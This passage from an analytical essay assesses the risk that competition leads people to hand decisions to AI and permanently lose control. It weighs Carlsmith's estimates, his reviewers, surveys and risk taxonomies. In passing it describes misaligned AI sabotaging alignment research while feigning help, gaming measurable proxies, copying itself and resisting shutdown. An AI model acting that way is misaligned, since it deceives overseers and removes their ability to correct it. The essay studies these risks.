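These cases fit an objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He argues that gradual scenarios leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as conflict and mobilisation. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society that people cause because they *expect* AI to transform it, possibly well before the technology can.

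People respond to what they think AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. Jedlička notes that when companies dismiss staff, the public's view of who is responsible matters more politically than the real cause. For example, AI may have had little to do with workers' falling share of income, but voters could still blame it. Hindustan Times reports that anger over the cost of living helped the Democrats win the 2026 midterm elections, and quotes an investment strategist who expects politics to "push back" if workers' share keeps falling sharply.

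He also thinks the workers most affected by AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. His older examples give his case less support, because he concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s.

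The evidence supports him on the main point. OpenAI put more work into safety after an accident, California acted after the cars caused problems, and the people in the road experiment took the empty road without anyone organising them. An account that leaves out this feedback is incomplete, but how much the feedback matters depends on its strength. Suppose that each year firms stop reviewing 10 percent of the decisions that people still review, while strikes, laws and complaints bring back review for 5 percent of the decisions that people don't review. Human review then settles at a third of all decisions. If the second figure is only 1 percent, it settles at about 9 percent, so even permanent pushback can leave people with very little oversight.

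OpenAI and California reacted to AI that did something wrong, and Moonshot was trying to prevent misuse. Competent, obedient AI would give regulators fewer such reasons to act. It would still take people's jobs, so resistance to the pure competition route would probably come mainly from workers and voters, as in the screenwriters' strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of resistance to weaken as the economy stops needing workers.

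Jedlička adds that countries will move at different speeds. He thinks the European Union may be better able to cushion job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control companies' use of AI more tightly than the United States does. These differences make it less likely that human oversight will decline uniformly worldwide. But if some countries keep human officials while others don't, competition could favour those that don't. Different rules therefore protect oversight only if the stricter countries can maintain theirs under competitive pressure.

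He acknowledges how uncertain this is. A revolt might fail and strengthen the existing order for decades, or events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. His view is therefore hard to test, because ten quiet years of growing delegation would fit both his account and that of Kulveit and colleagues.

### Could people take control back?

Delegating a task is different from irreversibly losing control, which means that nobody can take the task back even if nearly everyone wants to. None of the figures above measures irreversible loss, and a rise in delegation doesn't establish it. A company that gives AI 90 percent of its decisions but keeps trained staff may be safer than one that gives AI 50 percent and no longer has anyone who can make them.

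In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track who decides, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

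For example, suppose a freight licensing board has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members.

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
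| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first of the five members with an AI removes six of the ten three-member majorities that humans could form on their own, even though four members are still human. This count treats the AI as an independent voter. If it votes exactly as the minister wants, the minister, rather than the AI, has gained the seat.

The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. One human dictator would also fit that description, so who is in the coalition matters as much as the number. Counting votes would also miss agenda control, since five human members may vote freely on two licences that an AI picked from a list of fifty.

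Boudreaux said in RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that the team was still developing "agency audits" based on this method of measurement. He suggested watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Override rates can fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and reviewers catch 8, and later it makes 2 in 100 and they catch 1. Overrides fell from 8 percent to 1 percent mostly because the AI improved, but reviewers also went from catching 80 percent of the mistakes to catching 50 percent. An employer could separate the two effects by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

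Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might be permanent. The AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two reasons apply to the pure competition route, but the first doesn't, because an obedient AI would step aside when told to. MIT describes a theoretical model in which very accurate AI agents discourage people from learning for themselves and so reduce the knowledge a society shares, possibly past a tipping point. Modestly accurate AI can benefit people on balance in that model, so the skills problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate.

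A few hints suggest how hard it would be to stop relying on AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These answers show how much the researchers value the agents, though they might manage better without them than they expect. California's freeway ban is an actual reversal, and it was possible because human drivers were still available.

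Hugging Face researcher Margaret Mitchell told CBS News that companies should build in "strategic friction", fixed points at which a person has to take part in the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also check whether they could restore human decision-making. A freight company could suspend its AI agents for a week to see whether staff can still plan deliveries. If it did so alone, it would probably lose some of that week's customers to rivals, so the test may not happen unless a regulator requires it of every firm.

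## How much would counting this route change the estimated risk?

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out the competition route, so an estimate of total existential risk from AI ought to be higher. How much higher depends on how likely competition is to disempower people, and on how much of that danger other estimates already include under names such as misalignment.

### What the published estimates cover

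In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his premises a rough probability, and Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review his report and give their own. The table compares his figures with those of two reviewers: Ben Garfinkel, who had already questioned the classic arguments for AI risk, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. Each figure is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland |
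|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% |
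| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 30% |

Garfinkel and Lifland differ by at most a factor of five on any single premise, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 75. Other reviewers were even further apart, from Thorstad's 0.00002 percent to the 77 percent or more given by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith's own results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and he wrote that his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his best guess to more than 10 percent.

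These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 1 looks low now that AI agents do a good deal of the research at OpenAI. If the first two premises were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, his total would be 9.9 percent and Garfinkel's 1.7 percent. The other four might well change too, because the early arrival of capable agents left less time to work out how to align them.

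The reviewers' totals also leave out the competition route, because they cover only the same six-step path. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, whose total was 12 percent, came close to raising the subject. He wanted the report to say more about the possibility that people would give AI power voluntarily.

### Counting the same disaster twice

Anyone who adds the competition route to one of these totals has to leave out the cases it already includes. Davidson thinks little would remain. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misaligned AI and power concentration, but not as an important risk in its own right. He accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which people solve alignment and every human still loses power. But he guesses that these are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by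 misalignment, mainly because loyal AI could look after its owners' interests and only a few leaders would have to cooperate. On that guess, someone who gives misalignment a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would add about one percentage point for the competition route.

Even if Davidson is right, Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover everything else that people call gradual disempowerment. It excludes power concentration and any catastrophe that misaligned AI causes without seeking power. Someone who dismisses a scenario as "just misalignment" could therefore wrongly assume that the 5 percent estimate covers it.

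Both kinds of disaster could also happen in the same future, one after the other. Duvenaud told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that this is the future he finds most likely: gradual disempowerment gets some way, and then alignment fails or something takes over much faster. He said the faster loss of power could also be a coup. He thinks people would be more vulnerable to it once they had less connection to the state and understood less of what was going on.

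Suppose that in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, competition takes away most of people's influence, and that in 8 of those 20 a misaligned AI then seizes the rest. In 2 other futures, a misaligned AI takes over without competition weakening people first. The risk from misaligned AI is then 10 percent. Counting the competition route adds the 12 futures in which no misaligned AI takes over, which raises the total risk to 22 percent. Adding all 20 would give 30 percent, because 8 futures would be counted twice.

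Those 12 points understate the harm competition does in this example, because a treaty that kept people in charge might also have prevented the 8 takeovers that followed a loss of influence. The correction to Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much people could gain by reducing competitive pressure.

### Would half-aligned AI stay that way?

The hardest cases to sort involve AI that neither seeks power nor fully serves its users. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as an idea when applied to this kind of AI. If AI were badly misaligned, the main danger would be a takeover of the kind Carlsmith describes, and if it were very well aligned, Davidson expects people would keep control. But he doubts AI would stay in between for long.

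His reason is that people would set AI to work on alignment. He imagines millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, working on the problem for years during gradual disempowerment. In five years, one million of them at 100 times human speed would do the equivalent of 500 million years of human research. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more.

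Less well-aligned systems might make no progress. They might sabotage the research while pretending to help, which would again be power-seeking. Or they might do only what earns them a reward, without helping much or hiding anything. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it. He finds it plausible that they would then end up with AI that is either truly aligned or seeking power on a global scale.

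This argument is strong if the main obstacle is a shortage of research, but weaker if alignment keeps getting harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex, which Davidson admits is possible. He also suggests that a society caught up in competition might spend a shrinking share of its resources on alignment. And a high alignment tax could keep AI half-aligned even after researchers knew how to do better.

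Davidson compares this kind of half-aligned AI to a scenario that Christiano called "going out with a whimper" in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It is easier to train AI to pursue something people can measure than something they can't. For example, AI can learn to reduce reported crimes more easily than to prevent crime, or to increase someone's wealth on paper more easily than their real control over resources. At first people notice the worst results and correct them. But as AI does more of society's work and reasoning, the measurable substitutes increasingly determine what happens, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

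Christiano's scenario falls between the two routes. It isn't pure competition, because the AI pursues faulty objectives. But premise 4 requires the AI to seek power, and a system that reduces reported crime by discouraging people from calling the police may not be seeking power. The premise could apply if the system also manipulated the officials who might change its targets. Davidson has in mind AI that is perhaps somewhat better aligned than Christiano's, which makes such manipulation less likely. A total that added the pure competition route to Carlsmith's six premises would still miss some cases like Christiano's.

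### The case for a larger figure

Kulveit disagrees with Davidson partly because they use "aligned" differently. In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit says that "aligned" fairly commonly means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't "egregiously bad". He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like that, and wouldn't have to end in power concentration. He would accept Davidson's claim if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But by that standard, the competition route would be almost impossible by definition, because any AI that helped produce a world nobody wanted would count as misaligned.

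Davidson replied that if AI met Kulveit's more modest standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI seeking power. Another commenter pointed out that AI this well aligned would hardly be seeking power either. Davidson agreed and accepted a clearer version of his point, that futures with such AI contribute much less to his overall worry. That leaves open how dangerous competition would be after people had solved alignment. It could be the biggest danger left in such futures and still add little to the total risk if those futures are unlikely.

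One of the paper's authors objected that Davidson had asked whether gradual disempowerment was about as likely as an AI takeover or a coup, when it might only need to be likely enough to deserve attention. The author also called misalignment an "extremely weak condition", since today's systems aren't aligned and, in the author's view, gradual disempowerment has already begun. Davidson qualified his wording in response. The point about misalignment supports a larger figure for gradual disempowerment in general, but not for the pure competition route, which assumes obedient AI.

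In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a much higher estimate, an 85 percent chance of human extinction by 2050. He puts a 35 percent chance on humanity losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dying out as a result, and a further 50 percent chance on people gradually giving up control of the Earth to AGI and dying out from pollution, exhausted resources or war.

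To avoid double counting, he includes in the 35 percent any case where people lose control of an AI and it then builds an industrial economy that kills them. The 50 percent therefore comes entirely from the other 65 percent of futures, so his estimates imply about a 77 percent chance that humanity dies out even if it never loses control of an AI in the first way. On Davidson's guess, by contrast, someone who starts from a 10 percent risk of misalignment would put the comparable figure at around 1 percent.

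However, Critch's 50 percent isn't an estimate of the pure competition route. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he says he expects a growing and increasingly powerful share of people to be "okay with" an economy that leads to human extinction. In the comments, he calls their outlook successionism. In the freight world, by contrast, hardly anyone wants the outcome.

One commenter doubted that a slow industrial process would be the cause of death, because AI powerful enough to cause extinction in the next decade would give somebody quicker ways to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within a decade, but his estimate runs to 2050. Another commenter argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so AI that helped them see it coming could do a lot of good. That is a serious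 objection to a figure as high as 50 percent, but it is weaker against disempowerment without extinction, which people might not recognise as a disaster until late.

Duvenaud's estimate is also high but harder to use. He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 percent by 2100, and gave competition as the reason. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only a total. Duvenaud expects both kinds to occur together, so adding his total to Carlsmith's estimate would count many futures twice.

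He also said his estimate would fall to perhaps 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future full of flourishing competition was valuable in itself. His main fear would then be a stable ruler with bad values who stopped the competition. Most of his 70 to 80 percent therefore depends on how he values the beings that would replace us, so someone could agree with all his predictions about who would end up in control and still give a much lower estimate.

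### Adding the two risks

To avoid counting a future twice, one can count the competition route only in futures where misaligned AI hasn't already caused the catastrophe:

total = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Here A is a catastrophe through Carlsmith's six premises, and B is one through the competition route. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats, which bears on the probability of B when A does not happen.

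These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't estimates. Suppose the chance of A is 10 percent. The total is then 10.9 percent if competition would cause a catastrophe in 1 percent of the remaining futures, and 19 percent if it would in 10 percent of them.

| Chance of A | Total if B has a 1% chance given not A | Total if B has a 5% chance given not A | Total if B has a 10% chance given not A |
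|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 5.95% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 19% |
| 40% | 40.6% | 43% | 46% |

Leaving out competition matters more when the risk from misaligned AI is low. With A at 40 percent and B at 5 percent, competition adds only 3 points to a total of 43 percent. With A at 1 percent and B still at 5 percent, it adds 4.95 points to a total of 5.95 percent, or about five sixths of the risk. So if researchers greatly reduced the risk Carlsmith estimates, most of the remaining risk could come from competition, which his estimate leaves out.

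That comparison assumes that the chance of B stays at 5 percent as alignment improves, but B could rise or fall. Good alignment would give people honest advisers, but it would also strengthen the case for dropping human review. Suppose alignment research reduces A from 10 percent to 1 percent. If honest advisers also reduce B from 5 percent to 2 percent, the total falls from 14.5 percent to about 3 percent. If firms and governments instead drop human review faster, and B rises to 15 percent, the total rises to nearly 16 percent. B would have to reach about 13.6 percent to cancel the benefit of the research.

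Lifland's review gives a rough example with real estimates. He put the six premises at 30 percent and any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at about 35 to 40 percent. The difference implies that AI would cause a catastrophe in about 7 to 14 percent of the futures in which at least one premise fails. Those catastrophes could also result from power concentration, misuse or misaligned AI that doesn't fit the premises, so his number for competition alone, if he had one, must have been lower.

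On Davidson's view, counting this route would add one percentage point, which is small compared with the uncertainty in Carlsmith's own estimate, which varied by nine points with his mood. On a view closer to Critch's, the omitted risk is larger than the risk Carlsmith estimated.

### Does multiplying six premises hide other ways to fail?

Soares and Lifland both objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. It requires six premises to hold for a disaster to occur, and readers can lower the estimated risk at each one. Soares thinks the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that would be a position in which *nobody* will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Asking whether a particular set of systems will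 disempower humanity makes it easy to forget how many developers have to be careful.

Suppose people keep control only if alignment works, no small group seizes power, and competition doesn't push everyone out of the important decisions. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that people keep control is about 73 percent. Someone who considered only alignment would report a 10 percent risk instead of 27 percent.

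The number of steps can also distort the estimate for a single path. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent can't get above 53 percent after multiplying six of them, however strong the evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent but put his overall figure at 65 percent, partly because he worried about this effect. Garfinkel was surprised that his total was only 0.4 percent, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought having so many steps might have lowered his estimate, but also that the argument might need that many.

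Carlsmith anticipated much of this, warning that readers might be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he assigned probabilities to the three-premise version of his argument and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must be true for a disaster to happen.

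Carlsmith told Lifland that a focus on good outcomes would be too broad, because it would require estimating the chances that people misuse aligned AI, that the future turns out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and that something unrelated to AI goes wrong. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

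Lifland's reply applies well to the competition route, although neither he nor Soares was writing about it. Even if every AI were loyal, a good outcome wouldn't be secure while firms and states were still under pressure to remove people from their decisions. But having many ways to fail doesn't by itself make failure likely. Ten separate routes with a 0.1 percent chance each would add only about one percentage point, so we still need evidence that competition is one of the likelier routes.

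### What do survey answers include?

One might try to measure the missing part with a survey, by asking some people about the risk from AI in general and others about the risk from AI that humans can't control, then comparing the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that did something close to this. Each researcher saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

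In the general version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this outcome. Their median answer was 5 percent, and 47 percent of them answered 10 percent or more. Another 661 researchers estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. Their median answer was 10 percent, and 51 percent answered 10 percent or more. In the third version, which limited the general question to the next 100 years, 41 percent answered 10 percent or more.

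The question that names loss of control covers only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than that of the general question. No researcher gave contradictory answers, because nobody answered both questions. But subtracting the loss-of-control median from the general median, to find the risk from everything else, gives minus 5 percent. The doubling of the median also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Many people answer in round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points in the share who said 10 percent or more was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. With groups of this size, that difference could be chance.

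Other answers in the survey suggest that some researchers weren't thinking mainly of power-seeking AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below 50 percent. The researchers also rated 11 worrying scenarios, including one in which nearly full automation leaves most people economically powerless. For each scenario, more than 30 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So the idea behind the competition route worried a fair number of them before it had its current name, but these ratings don't show how probable they thought it was.

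Questions about extinction alone would miss much of the competition route, since people could survive but lose all their influence. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. Both are lower than the AI researchers' 5 and 10 percent, but the people asked, the deadline and the outcome all differ, so we can't attribute the gap to disempowerment without extinction.

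Newer surveys don't separate the two routes either. Grace ran the researcher survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had come to the field because they were worried, so a high figure is unsurprising. Their comments show that they understood the question differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans were gone. Another thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance of happening but might not make the future bad.

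*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the general question to an audience at Harvard University and got an average of 50.5 percent before the event, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. The Harvard version asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, had respondents choose a probability range instead of giving their own number, and went to people who had chosen to attend. It was also asked more than two years later, after a good deal of progress in AI. The two averages don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

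In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the general question in November. Their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of human researchers had ranged from 0 to 70 percent. When the models had to choose the most likely main cause from four options, on average 88 percent of their answers named loss of control over AI and 10 percent named competitive pressure.

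Multiplying the 10 percent risk by the 10 percent of answers that named competition would be a mistake, even though the result, one percentage point, is what Davidson's ratio would suggest. Each model could name only one cause, so a model that chose loss of control might still have given competition a large role. The competition option also included rivals deploying unsafe AI, which belongs mostly to Carlsmith's route. And Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what the models learned from human writing, including published polls, so they provide little independent support for any of the human estimates.

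## How do other accounts of AI risk make room for it?

Anyone estimating the risk from competition first has to decide how to fit it into an account of AI risk. They could widen Carlsmith's fourth premise to cover the freight scenario, write a separate argument for that scenario, or start from the harm and then classify its causes.

### Widening premise 4

If premise 4 said only that AI will cause nearly all of humanity to lose its influence, no matter how, the freight world would satisfy it, and so would a coup by a few people with loyal AI.

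Besides changing premise 4, the argument would have to drop premise 3, since people could lose control even if alignment is easy, and premise 5, since the new premise 4 already contains it. The remaining argument is that capable AI is possible, people have strong reasons to use it, nearly everyone loses their influence as a result, and this is a catastrophe.

This version covers more, but the probability of its third step is very hard to estimate. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems pursue objectives that nobody gave them, and adjust their estimate for Carlsmith's premise 4 accordingly. With the wide premise, two people might both estimate 20 percent, one because of misaligned AI and the other because of competition. If every developer then adopted a method that reliably prevented unintended power-seeking, the first person's estimate should fall to almost nothing, while the second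 person's should stay the same or even rise.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what safety researchers should study, defines loss of control almost this widely. It includes people passively ceding control as well as AI actively undermining it. But the warning signs it lists are behaviors such as an AI copying itself without permission, resisting shutdown and improving its own supporting software. An obedient freight AI would show none of them, so the wide definition doesn't help much if researchers measure only active undermining.

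### A second chain of premises

A separate argument can keep Carlsmith's method and replace the cause. Assume that AI systems do what their operators intend, and consider the years up to 2070:

1. AI will be able to replace people, at an affordable cost, in most of the roles that give them influence.
2. Rivalry between firms and between states will reward those that drop human oversight.
3. Attempts to coordinate will fail to remove that reward.
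4. Human influence will fall across the economy and the state together.
5. The loss will become permanent.
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, as in the original. Kulveit and colleagues also build their argument from six claims, but they start from what keeps economies and states serving people today. They discuss competition, failed coordination and permanence elsewhere in the paper, but not as separate claims. Stating these steps separately makes it easier to see where critics disagree.

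Premises 1 and 2 are the least disputed. Davidson, for example, accepts that people will stop earning wages. Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason to expect premise 2 to hold, which is that the law makes human workers expensive. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI carries few equivalent costs. Replacing a worker with AI therefore saves more than the worker's wage, although a government could reduce that saving by taxing AI.

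Premise 3 is much more contested. Jedlička expects people to react to AI before it can transform society. His *Why do we need social singularity?* illustrates the power of expectations with a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Expectations could push governments to act early, but they could also make coordination harder, because a government that expects its rival to remove human commanders has a reason to remove its own first.

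The Montreal Protocol is at least one encouraging precedent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol to phase them out in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. If rules for human oversight also took 15 years to agree on, there would be plenty of time in the freight firms' slow case but not in the fast one. Oversight is also harder to police, because an inspector can test for a banned chemical but can't easily tell whether a reviewer has thought about the plan she approved.

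Davidson's objections about owners with loyal AI apply mainly to premise 4. That premise has to mean that *nearly all* humans lose influence, including those owners. Otherwise, the argument describes power concentration.

Premise 5 depends partly on how quickly people lose the ability to take over again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, cites a study in which clinicians who had used AI for three months became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without it. The loss is small, and practice might reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more worrying process in which people stop training for a job as soon as they expect AI to take it. A country could then run short of qualified officials before AI was ready to replace them.

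The table gives an observation that would count against each premise.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI can replace people | AI keeps failing at a large class of important jobs for many years, while improving at others |
| 2. Rivalry rewards dropping oversight | Firms with human review grow at least as fast as similar firms without it, over a decade or more |
| 3. Coordination fails | Rival countries require human review, and inspections show that firms comply even when it costs them business |
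| 4. Influence falls in both areas | Wages become a small share of income, but voters can still change what automated ministries and companies do |
| 5. The loss is permanent | A country returns decisions to people after years of automation and doesn't fall behind its rivals |
| 6. It is a catastrophe | Reversible trials of government by AI leave people, and any other beings affected, with much better lives |

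None of these would be conclusive. For premise 1, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, and other studies that found fewer young people working in the most exposed occupations. All of them tested what employers had done with the AI of 2025 or earlier, but the premise is about what AI will be able to do by 2070. Evidence can settle even less about premise 6, because people who agreed on every fact about the trials could still disagree about how much self-government is worth.

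Most of the disagreement about the total probability comes from the middle premises. Someone who gives the six premises 90, 90, 70, 60, 60 and 80 percent gets a total of about 16 percent. A sceptic who agrees about premises 1, 2 and 6 but gives premises 3, 4 and 5 only 20 percent each gets about 0.5 percent. These figures are illustrative and apply only to futures in which AI stays obedient.

That assumption is the main drawback of a second chain. It keeps the two arguments separate, so no future is counted twice, but it leaves gaps between them. Neither chain covers the half-aligned AI that Christiano describes or a small group that uses loyal AI to rule everyone else. Covering those would require a third and a fourth chain, and something might still be left out.

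### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Starting from the harm avoids such gaps. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell do this in a paper whose title stands for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrow the fault tree from safety engineering. An engineer puts the accident at the top of the tree and works down through the conditions that could have led to it. In their tree, the accident is any harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, and the questions are about the technology's creators:

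1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the heading is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. If there is such a group, did it expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. If it expected a major impact, did it also expect a substantial risk? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. If it expected the risk, did it intend to harm anyone? If not, this is "willful indifference".
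5. If it intended harm, was it acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so every harm falls under some heading. Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

The freight example belongs under diffusion of responsibility, since many developers built the AI, many firms used it, and none of them caused the outcome alone. Critch and Russell retell the production web story under this heading, and the steps they draw from it are close to premises 2 and 3 above. They add that automated companies prefer to deal with each other because the deals close faster, a pressure the freight example leaves out. A firm that kept its reviewers could therefore lose suppliers as well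 as customers.

The outcome could fall under a different heading, because the tree's first question is about who created the technology. If every freight firm bought its AI from the same developer, that developer might count as the accountable group, and the same outcome would then move to "worse than expected", or to "willful indifference" if the developer had foreseen it. A world in which people are rich but have no influence also belongs in the tree only if someone has already decided that it is harmful.

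None of the five questions is about whether the AI is obedient, which is a bigger drawback for anyone estimating risk. The production web, in which the companies' objectives turn out to be incompatible with human survival, is classed under diffusion of responsibility along with the freight firms. Adding the risk from that category to Carlsmith's estimate would therefore count some cases of misaligned AI twice.

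The heading is more useful for deciding what to do. Critch and Russell compare the problem to small amounts of lead in food, which nobody notices in a single meal but which damage people's minds over time. Regulators prevent this by testing food, and the paper proposes something similar for algorithms. Part of the job would be to assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated economy, which a ministry that looked only at freight couldn't do.

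### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts catastrophes by how they develop. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt event on a huge scale, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate drift into war.

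Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, the freight world builds up slowly, involves many AI systems and lets trouble in one area worsen trouble in another. But nothing in it has to collapse. The lorries could run on time for centuries while people had no say in where they went. By her definition, it would become an accumulative catastrophe only if something like a power failure later proved impossible to repair because nobody understood the system any more. It isn't a decisive catastrophe either, so a smooth and permanent handover fits neither of her two types.

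Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as he does Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. That is slightly unfair to her, because her diagram of accumulative risk shows local recoveries, though the overall trend is towards greater fragility. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is real, and that it calls for monitors in many sectors who share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. By contrast, she thinks decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI.

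### Gradual loss of control as a category

Chin's paper describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Gradual loss of control seems to fit the freight world closely. Chin codes it as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, which means that small causes can interact to produce disproportionate effects.

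Those three codes fit the freight world well, though "unintentional" is a loose description of managers who saw what was coming. Chin's code for the reach of the risk, "internalized", fits badly. It means that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, but many of the people who lose their influence in the freight world have nothing to do with the industry. Two other codes are unclear, because Chin's discussion lists competency and order (whether the harm is direct or knock-on) as variable, while the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order".

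Chin also traces a path from cause to harm, in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need. This follows the story of gradual disempowerment, but Chin defines the category in Kasirzadeh's terms, with a critical event that triggers a catastrophe. Chin's historical precedent, the "flash crash" of May 2010, also has such an event. Trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, which then rebounded, all within half an hour. Chin points out that traders had spent years automating the market before it failed in minutes. The crash shows how programs from different firms can do damage together, but it was sudden, obvious and reversible, unlike a slow loss of influence.

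Chin doesn't estimate probabilities and says each path is only one of many possible scenarios. The freight world would fall under the category, which has a clearer name than Critch and Russell's, but the codes don't separate obedient AI from misaligned AI either.

### Active and passive loss of control

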